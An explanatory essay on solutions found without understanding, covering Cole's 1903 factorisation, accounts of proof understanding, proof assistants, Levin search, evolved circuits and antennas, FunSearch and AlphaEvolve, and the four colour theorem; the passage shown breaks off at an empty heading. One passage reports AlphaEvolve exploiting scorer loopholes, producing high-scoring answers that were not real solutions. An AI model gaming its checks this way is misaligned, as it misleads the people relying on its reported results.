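# Solutions without understanding: computer proofs, blind search and AI results that no one can explain

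## Finding, checking and understanding a solution

A person can know that a solution to a problem is correct without being able to say why it works. Such solutions come from lucky guesses, searches that try every possibility and, increasingly, AI systems, and often a computer checks them as well. They became controversial in mathematics in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Much of the argument since then has been about what understanding means and who or what might have it.

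An older and much smaller case already has all the parts. On 31 October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society in New York, in which he split a 21-digit number into two factors:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century French scholar, had listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole worked out the number on the board without speaking, then moved over, multiplied its two factors and got the same result. In 1911 he told the mathematician E. T. Bell that the search had taken "three years of Sundays".

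Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, explains how he factored 2⁶⁷ − 1. Number theory restricts the possible factors (each must leave remainder 1 on division by 67, for example), and Cole collected a table of further restrictions. He used these to search the first sixteen million numbers for a factor and found none. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², because this equals (x − y)(x + y) and the right x would give him both factors. Each restriction in his table left about a quarter of the candidates for x, compared with half of the candidates for a factor. The remaining candidates included the series 1,160,932,384 + 1,323,536,760k, and k = 287 gave the right x. Factoring this 21-digit number without a computer was a feat. Pomerance, in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls that even in 1970 hard 20-digit numbers were barely within reach.

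Checking Cole's factorization of 2⁶⁷ − 1 takes one multiplication. This easy check was the real advance, because mathematicians already had good reason to think the number composite. PrimePages' *193707721*, a web entry on the smaller factor, records that Édouard Lucas had shown this in 1876, but his method does not produce factors. Anyone who accepted his result therefore had to trust that he had made no mistake in a long calculation. *How Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1 in 1903*, a draft reconstruction of the work, makes this point against Bell's more dramatic account. Cole's two factors are a certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm a solution without repeating the search for it.

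A solution here is any answer, proof, object or design that meets a problem's stated conditions, however it was reached. The generator is whatever produces candidate solutions, and the selector is whatever tests them and keeps the ones that work. Cole did both, proposing values and striking them out. An insight is the step or idea that solves the problem, whether or not any feeling or understanding comes with it. Cole's insight was to sift for x instead of for a factor, and a program that hit on the same step by accident would have produced the same insight.

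The case also separates four things that usually occur together: finding a solution, knowing that it is correct, relying on it and understanding it. Cole found the factors, and everyone in the room could know that they were correct. Anyone can rely on them, for example to remove 2⁶⁶(2⁶⁷ − 1) from a list of candidate perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), since that number would be perfect only if 2⁶⁷ − 1 were prime. But the multiplication doesn't help anyone understand why 2⁶⁷ − 1 has these factors.

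Number theory partly explains the factor 193,707,721. If a prime q divides 2⁶⁷ − 1, then the remainders of the powers of 2 on division by q repeat with period 67. Fermat's little theorem implies that this period divides q − 1, so q must be one more than a multiple of 67, and 193,707,721 is 67 × 2,891,160 + 1. This explains the form of the factor but not why the multiplier is 2,891,160, and there may be no explanation of that number shorter than the calculation itself. When nobody can explain why a solution works, there may be no further explanation to find.

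### What it takes to understand a proof

There is usually more to understanding a proof than checking it. In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether a person who has checked every step of a proof has understood it. He thought some people would say yes, but most want to know why the steps come in this order and no other. They feel that something is missing as long as the order looks arbitrary rather than chosen by someone who keeps the goal in view.

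In *Understanding in Mathematics* (2024), Hamami and Morris turn Poincaré's remark into a definition. On their account, a person understands a proof when she has rationally reconstructed the plan behind it. They picture the plan as a tree. The intention to prove the theorem is at the top and splits into smaller intentions, which split again until each one calls for a single inference. The reader has to recover the tree and also reproduce, by her own reasoning, the decision behind every split. Verifying the proof requires none of this, only checking one inference at a time that each is valid.

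Their toy example is the statement that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, it can be written as 2k, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, it can be written as 2k + 1, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both are even, which completes the proof. A reader who understands the proof also sees why it treats even and odd numbers separately, a standard move for statements about all whole numbers. A harder test is to ask whether the statement still holds with 5 or 4 in place of 3. A reader who has only checked the algebra has to redo it, while one who has noticed that n² + 3n is n(n + 3), and that one of n and n + 3 is always even, can see at once that any odd number works and that 4 fails at n = 1.

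Hamami and Morris also discuss a proof that is easy to verify but hard to understand, which James McKay published in 1959. It concerns finite groups. A group is roughly a set with a multiplication that can always be undone. The proof shows that if a prime p divides the number of elements, n, then some element other than the identity (the element that acts like 1) gives the identity when p copies of it are multiplied together. McKay considers every list of p elements whose product is the identity. There are nᵖ⁻¹ such lists, because the first p − 1 entries can be chosen freely and determine the last. Moving the first entry of a list to the end gives a list whose product is still the identity. Repeating this move sorts the lists into cycles of p lists, except for those whose entries are all equal, which the move leaves unchanged. Since p divides the total number of lists, it must also divide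 the number of unchanged ones. The list made up entirely of identities is one of these, so there must be others, and each consists of p copies of an element that the theorem requires. Each step is easy, but McKay gives no hint of why anyone would begin by counting lists.

In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician and philosopher of mathematics Jeremy Avigad (2026) treats understanding as having abilities to reason. He compares two proofs that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 8² + 1². One proof expands brackets to show that (a² + b²)(c² + d²) equals (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². This proves the theorem but, in Avigad's view, leaves it mysterious. The other proof treats a² + b² as the "norm" of the complex number a + bi, a measure of its size. The norm of a product is the product of the norms,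 so the theorem follows in a line. Both proofs give the reader the same certainty, but the second also introduces ideas that number theorists use constantly elsewhere.

In an earlier paper, Avigad listed eleven abilities that people commonly have in mind when they say someone understands a proof. They include outlining it, picking out the key step, saying where it needs each hypothesis, and generalising it. Hamami and Morris consider this account compatible with theirs, which describes how a person arrives at such abilities. Avigad's account leaves open whether the abilities belong to a student, an expert, an algorithm, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians, which matters a good deal for machine-made results.

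Philosophers outside mathematics more often describe understanding as grasping reasons, or the connections between things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys these views, including Alison Hills's. Hills points out that a person can accept on someone else's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the needy, and still have only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. To understand, Hills says, the person needs "cognitive control" of the connection, which means being able to draw inferences from it. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt that this distinguishes understanding from ordinary knowledge, which takes abilities too. Even knowing that a traffic light is red involves being able to tell when it changes.

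The two approaches call for somewhat different evidence. If understanding is an ability, we can test it by setting tasks, which should be new because a student can memorize an explanation. Philosophers who think understanding means grasping a connection will want the same tasks done, but will treat success only as a sign of understanding, and only when the answer comes from seeing the connection. Neither side should accept the feeling of having understood as evidence. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly mistaken.

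The difference seldom matters in practice for human mathematicians, since Hills's control is itself an ability. It would matter for a program that passed every test. A workable definition draws on both views. Understanding, or grasp, is seeing why a solution works, and a person shows it by being able to explain, adapt, extend and repair the solution.

### Proofs that a computer can check

If checking a proof requires no view of its plan, a machine can do the checking. A formal proof is a proof written out in a logical language so fully that a program can check every step. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people write formal proofs and have them checked. Here is a complete one in Lean, adapted from Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of a tutorial:

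```
theorem t1 (p q : Prop) : p → q → p :=
  fun hp : p =>
  fun hq : q => hp
```

The top line states the theorem: for any two propositions p and q, if p is true, then if q is true, p is true. The next line assumes a proof of p and names it hp. The last line assumes a proof of q, names it hq, and gives hp as the result, because p is what remains to be proved.

The kernel is the small program inside the proof assistant that checks whether each step is valid. Here it confirms that hp proves p, the statement required at that point. If the last word were hq, the kernel would reject the proof, since hq proves q. The check doesn't depend on what p and q are about or why anyone wants the theorem.

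Longer proofs contain far too much detail to write this way, so people use tactics, programs that generate pieces of the formal proof. The kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, as Lean's reference manual explains. The developers of Rocq follow the same rule, the de Bruijn criterion, by keeping the part that everyone has to trust small, however complicated the rest becomes. *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes that a program of any complexity can produce a proof without anyone having to trust that program.

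In the terms that fit Cole's case, the formal proof is a certificate and the kernel is a selector. The kernel applies the same test whether the generator is a professor, a random process or a trained model. Even if a proof passes, the formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant. Avigad notes that many writers find that formal proofs do not convey the understanding that ordinary ones do.

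### Where understanding could lie

Can a correct breakthrough occur if neither the generator, its designer, the checker nor the community understands why the solution works? A breakthrough here means a solution to a problem that people had tried and failed to solve. If the question covered every kind of understanding, the answer would trivially be no, because somebody has to understand the problem well enough to say what would count as solving it. A programmer who writes an exhaustive search also understands why the search cannot miss a solution, but may have no idea why the solution it finds works.

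The understanding behind a solution may lie with its generator, the generator's designer or a checker. Cole understood his restrictions on the factors, a program that tosses coins understands nothing, and people disagree about whether trained models understand anything. If a programmer had read Cole's paper and built his trick with the two squares into a machine, the machine would find the factors by brute repetition, and only the programmer would understand why the method works. A referee who follows the plan of a proof as well as its steps might also understand this, unlike a kernel that only tests inferences.

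Understanding is hardest to locate in a community, because each member may understand part of a proof while nobody understands the whole, and because their understanding may come late. Hamami and Morris allow that someone may find a proof by luck, or from a faulty plan, and that later readers can still work out a rational plan for it. Philosophers disagree about whether luck can spoil understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn a false history book into a true one, and holds that she could still come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard thinks that she must get her grasp from a reliable source. But they disagree about a reader whose evidence is accidental. A mathematician who works through a proof found by luck has the proof itself as evidence, so the finder's luck does not spoil her understanding.

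"Nobody I know understands it" is a much weaker claim than a yes to the central question, though it is easy to confuse the two. It covers only the speaker's acquaintances, who may not include the few specialists able to follow the argument, and it leaves out the generator and the designer. Often it means only that nobody understands the whole thing. On Hamami and Morris's account, understanding comes in degrees, depending on how much of the plan a person has reconstructed, so a community can fall well short of full understanding and still understand a great deal. The claim may also stop being true over time.

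Establishing the stronger claim would require looking in each of the four places and finding no understanding in any of them. The claim that somebody surely understands it needs testing just as much, because people can overestimate their own understanding, as Keil's subjects did with the helicopter.

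## Lucky guesses and blind search

The simplest way to solve a problem without understanding it is to guess. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who has never been to the town of Larissa but has a true opinion about which road leads there. Travellers who follow him will arrive just as surely as if he knew the way. Meno wonders why people value knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down. He says that people tie an opinion down by working out why it is true.

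The lucky guide has a solution, and travellers can rely on it as long as nothing changes. But he doesn't understand it, because he can't adapt the route if a flood washes out a bridge, or explain his choice if a companion argues for another road.

Most philosophers think that this kind of luck keeps a true opinion from being knowledge. Kvanvig thinks his dyslexic reader still understands, because he takes understanding to depend on how a person connects her beliefs and not on where she got them. Pritchard uses an example to separate two kinds of luck. A man finds his house burned down and asks someone in a fire officer's uniform what caused the fire. She correctly blames faulty wiring. If she is a party guest in costume who made the answer up, Pritchard thinks the man neither knows nor understands why the house burned. If she is a real officer, but everyone else he might have asked was in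 costume, Pritchard thinks he understands why it burned but doesn't know why. Stephen Grimm disagrees because he takes understanding to be a kind of knowledge, so luck should undermine both or neither.

All three argue about people who found an explanation by luck. Someone who has only guessed an answer has no explanation that luck could undermine.

### A correct guess that nobody recognises

Suppose a clerk had written 193,707,721 on a slip of paper in 1880. This is the smaller factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1, so the slip would have held the solution that Cole presented in 1903. But a list of all 900 million nine-digit numbers would also have contained the factor. No one could have learned anything about 2⁶⁷ − 1 from the slip or the list without a reason to prefer one number to the others, which only a selector can supply. By this argument, an unrecognised guess is no breakthrough, whether it is a number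 or a formula.

The road to Larissa is only an apparent counterexample. Nobody checks the travellers' guess before they set out, but arriving checks it, because the wrong road would not take them there. Wrong guesses are therefore eliminated only after people have relied on them, which is tolerable for a day's walk but much less so for a bridge.

A harder case is the proof that Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher and engineer, published in 1952. It settled a question of Gauss's about which number systems have unique factorisation, but mathematicians thought it was flawed and ignored it until the late 1960s, when Harold Stark and others found it essentially sound. Mathematicians now credit Heegner with solving the problem in 1952, so a breakthrough can evidently come before anyone recognises it. But Heegner had reasons for his answer, which the clerk did not. Other mathematicians could also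 use his proof only once somebody had reread it, so a selector is still necessary, even if it is slow.

### Generate and test

If even a lucky guess needs a selector, the next step is to apply the selector to many guesses. This process, called generate-and-test, keeps the guesses that pass and builds on them. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge, from biological evolution to creative thought, come about this way. He called the process blind variation and selective retention. It needs a source of variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve those selected.

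Campbell called variation blind when correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones, and when a failed trial does not guide the next one towards the answer. Blind variation need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole sky moves in a regular pattern, but it is blind because it is no more likely to point at an aircraft than anywhere else.

The obvious objection is that people rarely search blindly. Cole, for example, had his table of restrictions to guide him. Campbell replied that such shortcuts are themselves knowledge produced by earlier blind variation and selection. This reply makes his theory hard to refute, since it can explain away any amount of foresight. But it does suggest asking how much earlier knowledge went into any successful search.

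### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that needs almost no such knowledge. It works on any problem whose solutions a program can check. The search runs every possible program at once but gives shorter programs more time. An n-bit program gets a share 2^−n of the total running time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. If the programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most one. Whenever a program produces an output, the checker tests it, and the search stops at the first output that passes.

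Suppose some program p would produce a solution and have it checked in t steps. After T steps of the whole search, p has received 2^−|p| × T steps, so it finishes by the time T reaches 2^|p| × t. A simple version that restarts the programs in each round takes at most about four times as long. Programs that crash, print nonsense or run forever use up only their own shares. Nobody has to know which program is p or prove that it works.

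For a 30-bit solver, the search can take up to 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, times as long as the solver alone. That is up to 12 days if the solver takes a millisecond and up to 34 years if it takes a second.

Levin's result proves that solving a problem doesn't require a generator that understands it. For any problem with a checker, one fixed search is as fast as the best program for that problem, up to a factor that does not grow with the size of the input. The person who starts the search only has to understand what counts as a solution. If there is a fast way to factor numbers that nobody has thought of, Levin's search already uses it. With the kernel of a proof assistant as its checker, the search would eventually find a formal proof of any theorem that has one.

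Nobody does mathematics this way because the search takes too long. Each additional bit in the solver's length doubles the search time. Three hundred bits are fewer than forty characters of ordinary text, but a solver of that length multiplies the time by about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of the value of understanding, because any knowledge that halves the number of candidates saves one bit. Each of Cole's restrictions left about a quarter of the candidates for x, so each saved about two bits.

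### An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna

Practical searches save far more by rewarding partial success. Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer, illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries whole combinations needs 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he needs about 500. An evolutionary algorithm depends on similar feedback. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes the next generation by combining and randomly changing the better ones.

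Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used such an algorithm to design an electronic circuit, in an experiment he presented in 1996. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz from one of 10 kHz (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). He used a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, but allowed the circuit only a 10 × 10 corner of it, with no clock or outside components. A signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasts about a hundred thousand times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

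A string of 1,800 bits configured the hundred cells. The algorithm started with fifty random strings and loaded each in turn onto the real chip. It then played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two. None of the first fifty circuits could tell the tones apart. The best one put out a constant five volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. The circuits had definitely improved by generation 650, and after about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no more errors. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else, and tested at most 250,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

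Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values and left them fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. The algorithm had scored circuits only on their behaviour, so the circuits it produced could rely on physical effects that designers of digital circuits deliberately exclude.

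The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that it had been exposed to during evolution, but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed testing future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that evolution would select for circuits that worked under all these conditions.

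NASA engineers took a similar precaution when they evolved an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites that launched in March 2006. They simulated small errors in each antenna's shape, because wire can't be bent perfectly. Each candidate was a list of instructions for building a wire shape, such as extending the wire or turning it by some angle. A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and the scorer compared the results with the mission's requirements. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the engineers adjusted the requirements and had a new design in about a month.

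The antenna that flew looks like a badly bent paper clip. No engineer would have drawn it, but it is less mysterious than Thompson's circuit. The simulator uses well-understood equations of electromagnetism, so engineers can calculate how this shape will radiate, but their only reason for choosing it over other shapes is its score.

### Language models that propose programs

Thompson's algorithm flipped bits without regard to what they did. More recent searches use a language model to propose changes. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced one from Google DeepMind, called FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and tried it on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position. The addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 counts as zero. For n = 2,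 the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no larger one exists. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set for n = 8 had 496 lists, and there were too many possible collections to try them all.

The researchers wrote a program that adds lists one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any that would break the rule. FunSearch searched only for the function that sets the priorities. It started with one that gave every list the same priority. At each step it gave the language model two earlier functions that had scored well and prompted it for a new version. The scorer ran the new function and counted the lists in the resulting cap set. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a function that produced a cap set of 512 lists.

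Because the result was a short program, people could read it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that it compared entries in mirrored positions, and used this to write out an explicit construction of the 512 lists. Reading the code helped even more on the related problem of how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then saw a symmetry in the program, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and raised the bound to 2.2202. This second gain was more than four times the first and depended on understanding part of the earlier solution.

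AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole programs instead of a single function. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, a human defines what to look for and the system works out how to get it. Their best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48, which works for matrices of complex numbers.

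Anyone can check such a method without knowing where it came from. It consists of three tables of coefficients that must satisfy 4,096 equations, which a computer can test exactly. Novikov and colleagues presented AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years, but that now looks doubtful, because Igor Kaporin published another 48-multiplication method over the complex numbers in 2024. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) prove in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of coordinates can turn Kaporin's method into one that uses only real numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) had already shown in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that AlphaEvolve's method can be converted, so the two methods are different. Dumas and his co-authors made the conversion by exploiting symmetries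 and guessing well, while Moran and colleagues give a general procedure for deciding when a conversion is possible. People can therefore adapt AlphaEvolve's method, even if nobody has a simple reason why 48 multiplications are enough.

Nobody has yet found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers using only 47 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists this as an open problem and warns that more computing power might solve it without giving any mathematical insight.

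Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but that his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new idea.

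In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) later lowered the best upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The exponent describes how the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. The researchers achieved about 60% of this small gain by reformulating the problem and designing a better optimisation method. AlphaEvolve then refined that method and produced the rest. Work on the exponent continued with *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* in October 2026.

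### How much the designer has to understand

All of these searches started with something their designers supplied, and one response is that the missing understanding is in the selector, where the designer put it. Removing the designer's contributions and seeing whether the search still works would test this.

Thompson's experience with the scorer supports the claim. In earlier experiments, he scored circuits only on whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and those experiments failed. The successful scorer measured the average voltage, which let the algorithm detect very small improvements. He also had to calibrate it to give a score of zero to circuits that simply connected their input to their output, because otherwise the search got stuck on these useless circuits.

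Georgiev and colleagues had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve. On a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, scoring by the number of contacts guided the search less well than scoring by the distances between the cylinders. On other problems the system exploited loopholes, for example when the scorer checked only selected points to test whether a function was positive. Someone who understood the problem had to recognise that the high-scoring answer was not a real solution.

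Designers also contribute by choosing the representation, the form that the search's candidates take. FunSearch usually did much better when people wrote the surrounding program and left only the critical function to evolve, which in Levin's terms made the solver shorter. The choice of problem also matters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch worked best with a fast scorer that could measure degrees of success, and they excluded theorem proving because they saw no good way to score a partial proof.

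Even a small hint can greatly improve a search. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry. Without a hint, it found sets that left out roughly q log q of the q² points. When they told it only that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more for large q, it quickly found much better constructions and eventually matched that number.

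Reports differ on how much work this takes. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both accounts could be right if setting up one problem takes hours and learning to pose problems well takes months. Georgiev and colleagues got better with practice, and they found that experts in a problem's subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users.

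The generator seems easier to replace. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. But the generator still matters. AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication became significantly worse when Novikov and colleagues stopped it from building on its earlier programs, or used only a small language model.

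So most of these searches would be hopelessly slow without the designer's understanding, although Levin's search shows that a bare checker is enough in principle. But the designer can understand the task and how to score it without understanding the solution. Thompson knew exactly what his circuit had to do and why his scorer rewarded it, and he still could not say how the unconnected cells helped.

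The language model's proposals, however, are not blind in Campbell's sense, because it learned from code that people wrote and uses some of their shortcuts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that the model in FunSearch made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied programs and occasionally an interesting idea. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model could beat the published bound on one fairly simple problem for a few dollars, but could not produce the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Better models evidently contribute more than variety, though what they contribute could still be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called competence without comprehension.

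## Computer proofs with too many cases for a person to read

A proof that no counterexample exists has to cover every case, whereas a search for a good antenna or a large cap set can stop as soon as it finds one. If people can reduce the problem to a finite list of cases, a computer can check them all, even when the list is far too long for anyone to read. A proof is surveyable if a competent person can read through it and check it. The 1976 proof of the four colour theorem was the first unsurveyable proof of a famous theorem.

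### How the four colour proof works

The four colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour, and each country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie, a former mathematics student, suggested it in 1852 after colouring the counties of England. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published a proof that was accepted for eleven years, until someone found an error in it. Later mathematicians kept its main ideas.

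Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. He showed that it must contain a country with at most five neighbours. If this country has four, it can be left blank while the others are coloured. If its neighbours are then red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it, no colour is left for the country itself. Kempe then followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it leaves red free. If it does, it separates the green and yellow neighbours, so he could swap green and yellow on the green neighbour's side and leave green free. Either way four colours are enough, so a smallest counterexample can't contain a country with four neighbours.

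Kempe tried to deal with a country with five neighbours by making two such swaps at once, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other. Mathematicians then looked for larger groups of countries, called configurations, to use instead of the single country with five neighbours. They could prove the theorem by finding a set of configurations that was unavoidable, which means that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. Each configuration in the set also had to be reducible, which means that a smallest counterexample can't contain it.

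Reducibility is the part that needs a computer. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, gives the example of the Birkhoff diamond, a group of four countries with five neighbours each, inside a ring of six others. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 extend after colour swaps like Kempe's. A person can check this, but a ring of 14 countries, the largest size that Appel and Haken needed, has 199,291 colourings. They estimated that a person would need about five years of 40-hour weeks to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

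To find unavoidable sets, the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented a method called discharging. It gives each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon (a country with five neighbours) gets 1, a hexagon gets 0 and a heptagon gets −1. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries, borders and meeting points, implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. The method then moves charge between countries without changing the total, so some country must still have a positive charge at the end. A list of all the surroundings in which this can happen is an unavoidable set.

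Paul Wernicke's unavoidable set of 1904 is a simple example. It has two members, a pair of adjacent pentagons and a pentagon next to a hexagon. Suppose a map contains neither pair, and every country has at least five neighbours. Every neighbour of a pentagon then has at least seven neighbours. Let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its neighbours, which leaves it with 0. Hexagons stay at 0. A heptagon starts at −1 and would become positive only with six neighbouring pentagons, but two of those would be adjacent. A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and countries with more neighbours fall further short. No country ends up with a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12, so every map whose countries all have at least five neighbours contains at least one of the two pairs.

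Nobody could show that Wernicke's pairs were reducible, so Appel and Haken needed larger configurations and a much more complicated procedure, with 487 rules for moving charge. Whenever positive charge ended up in a place with no reducible configuration nearby, they changed the rules to move it elsewhere. If the computer could not prove a configuration reducible within a time limit (90 minutes on one of their machines), they looked for replacements. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

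### What people checked by hand

Accounts of the 1976 proof give different numbers of configurations because Appel and Haken kept shortening their list. Their preprint had 1,936, according to Wilson. Some were repeats, and others were unnecessary because they contained smaller configurations from the same list. The published proof needed 1,482, and they later reduced this to 1,405. The figure of 1,834, which appears in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* and elsewhere, probably comes from an intermediate stage. The often-quoted figure of 633 belongs to a different proof, from 1997.

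The computer checked that the configurations were reducible, but people did the discharging. Appel and Haken had written a program to do it but abandoned it in 1975, because each improvement would have meant a major rewrite. Instead, they analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, with help from Haken's daughter Dorothea. Appel's daughter Laurel then read through the 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and correcting those fifty took five days. Appel and Haken report that the journal's referees checked the discharging from the complete notes and checked reducibility by running an independent program.

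*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's recollection that an early audience split by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were. The younger group's doubts had some basis, since a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, later found a mistake in the discharging that took Haken two weeks to correct.

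### Simpler, formal and faster proofs

Four graph theorists tried to read the computer proof of the four-colour theorem in 1993 and soon gave up. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues write that the computer's part bothered them less than the part meant to be checked by hand. As far as they knew, nobody had checked that part completely and independently. They spent a year building their own proof on the same plan, with 633 configurations and 32 rules. The reducibility half still needs a computer, but the other half can be checked by a person in a few months or by a computer in a few minutes.

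The French computer scientist Georges Gonthier turned this version into a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. He completed it in 2004 and announced it in 2005. Gonthier wrote the case-checking programs in Rocq and proved them correct there, so readers no longer have to trust separate programs, only Rocq's kernel and the formal statement of the theorem.

Gonthier's work settled whether the theorem was true, but it did not address the mathematician Ian Stewart's complaint that nobody could tell him why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists. Without an explanation, he wrote, the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

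A new proof makes the coincidence somewhat less surprising. Earlier proofs guaranteed only that a map contains one reducible configuration, or one short ring of countries that serves the same purpose, in a place where positive charge remained. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) show that these also occur in "flat" regions, where the charge evens out to zero. A map has many of them, in proportion to its size, and a computer can deal with many at a time, so it can colour a map of n countries in about n log n steps, compared with n² for the 1997 method. In October 2026 the same team reduced the number of steps to a constant multiple of n, in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*.

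The new proof is harder to survey than the old ones. It uses 8,202 configurations, including the 2,822 from Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), and no person needs to look at any of them. The programs also cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups, and all the checks take a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores. Inoue and colleagues want people to read and understand everything except the running of the programs. Their result is stronger than the four colour theorem, but unlike that theorem it has no formal proof and still depends on ordinary programs. A proof assistant would first need an accepted formal account of the programming language C++.

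The new proof shows where reducible configurations occur, but it still doesn't explain why four colours are enough. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, told Quanta Magazine (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*) that he would like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

### Is a computer proof an experiment?

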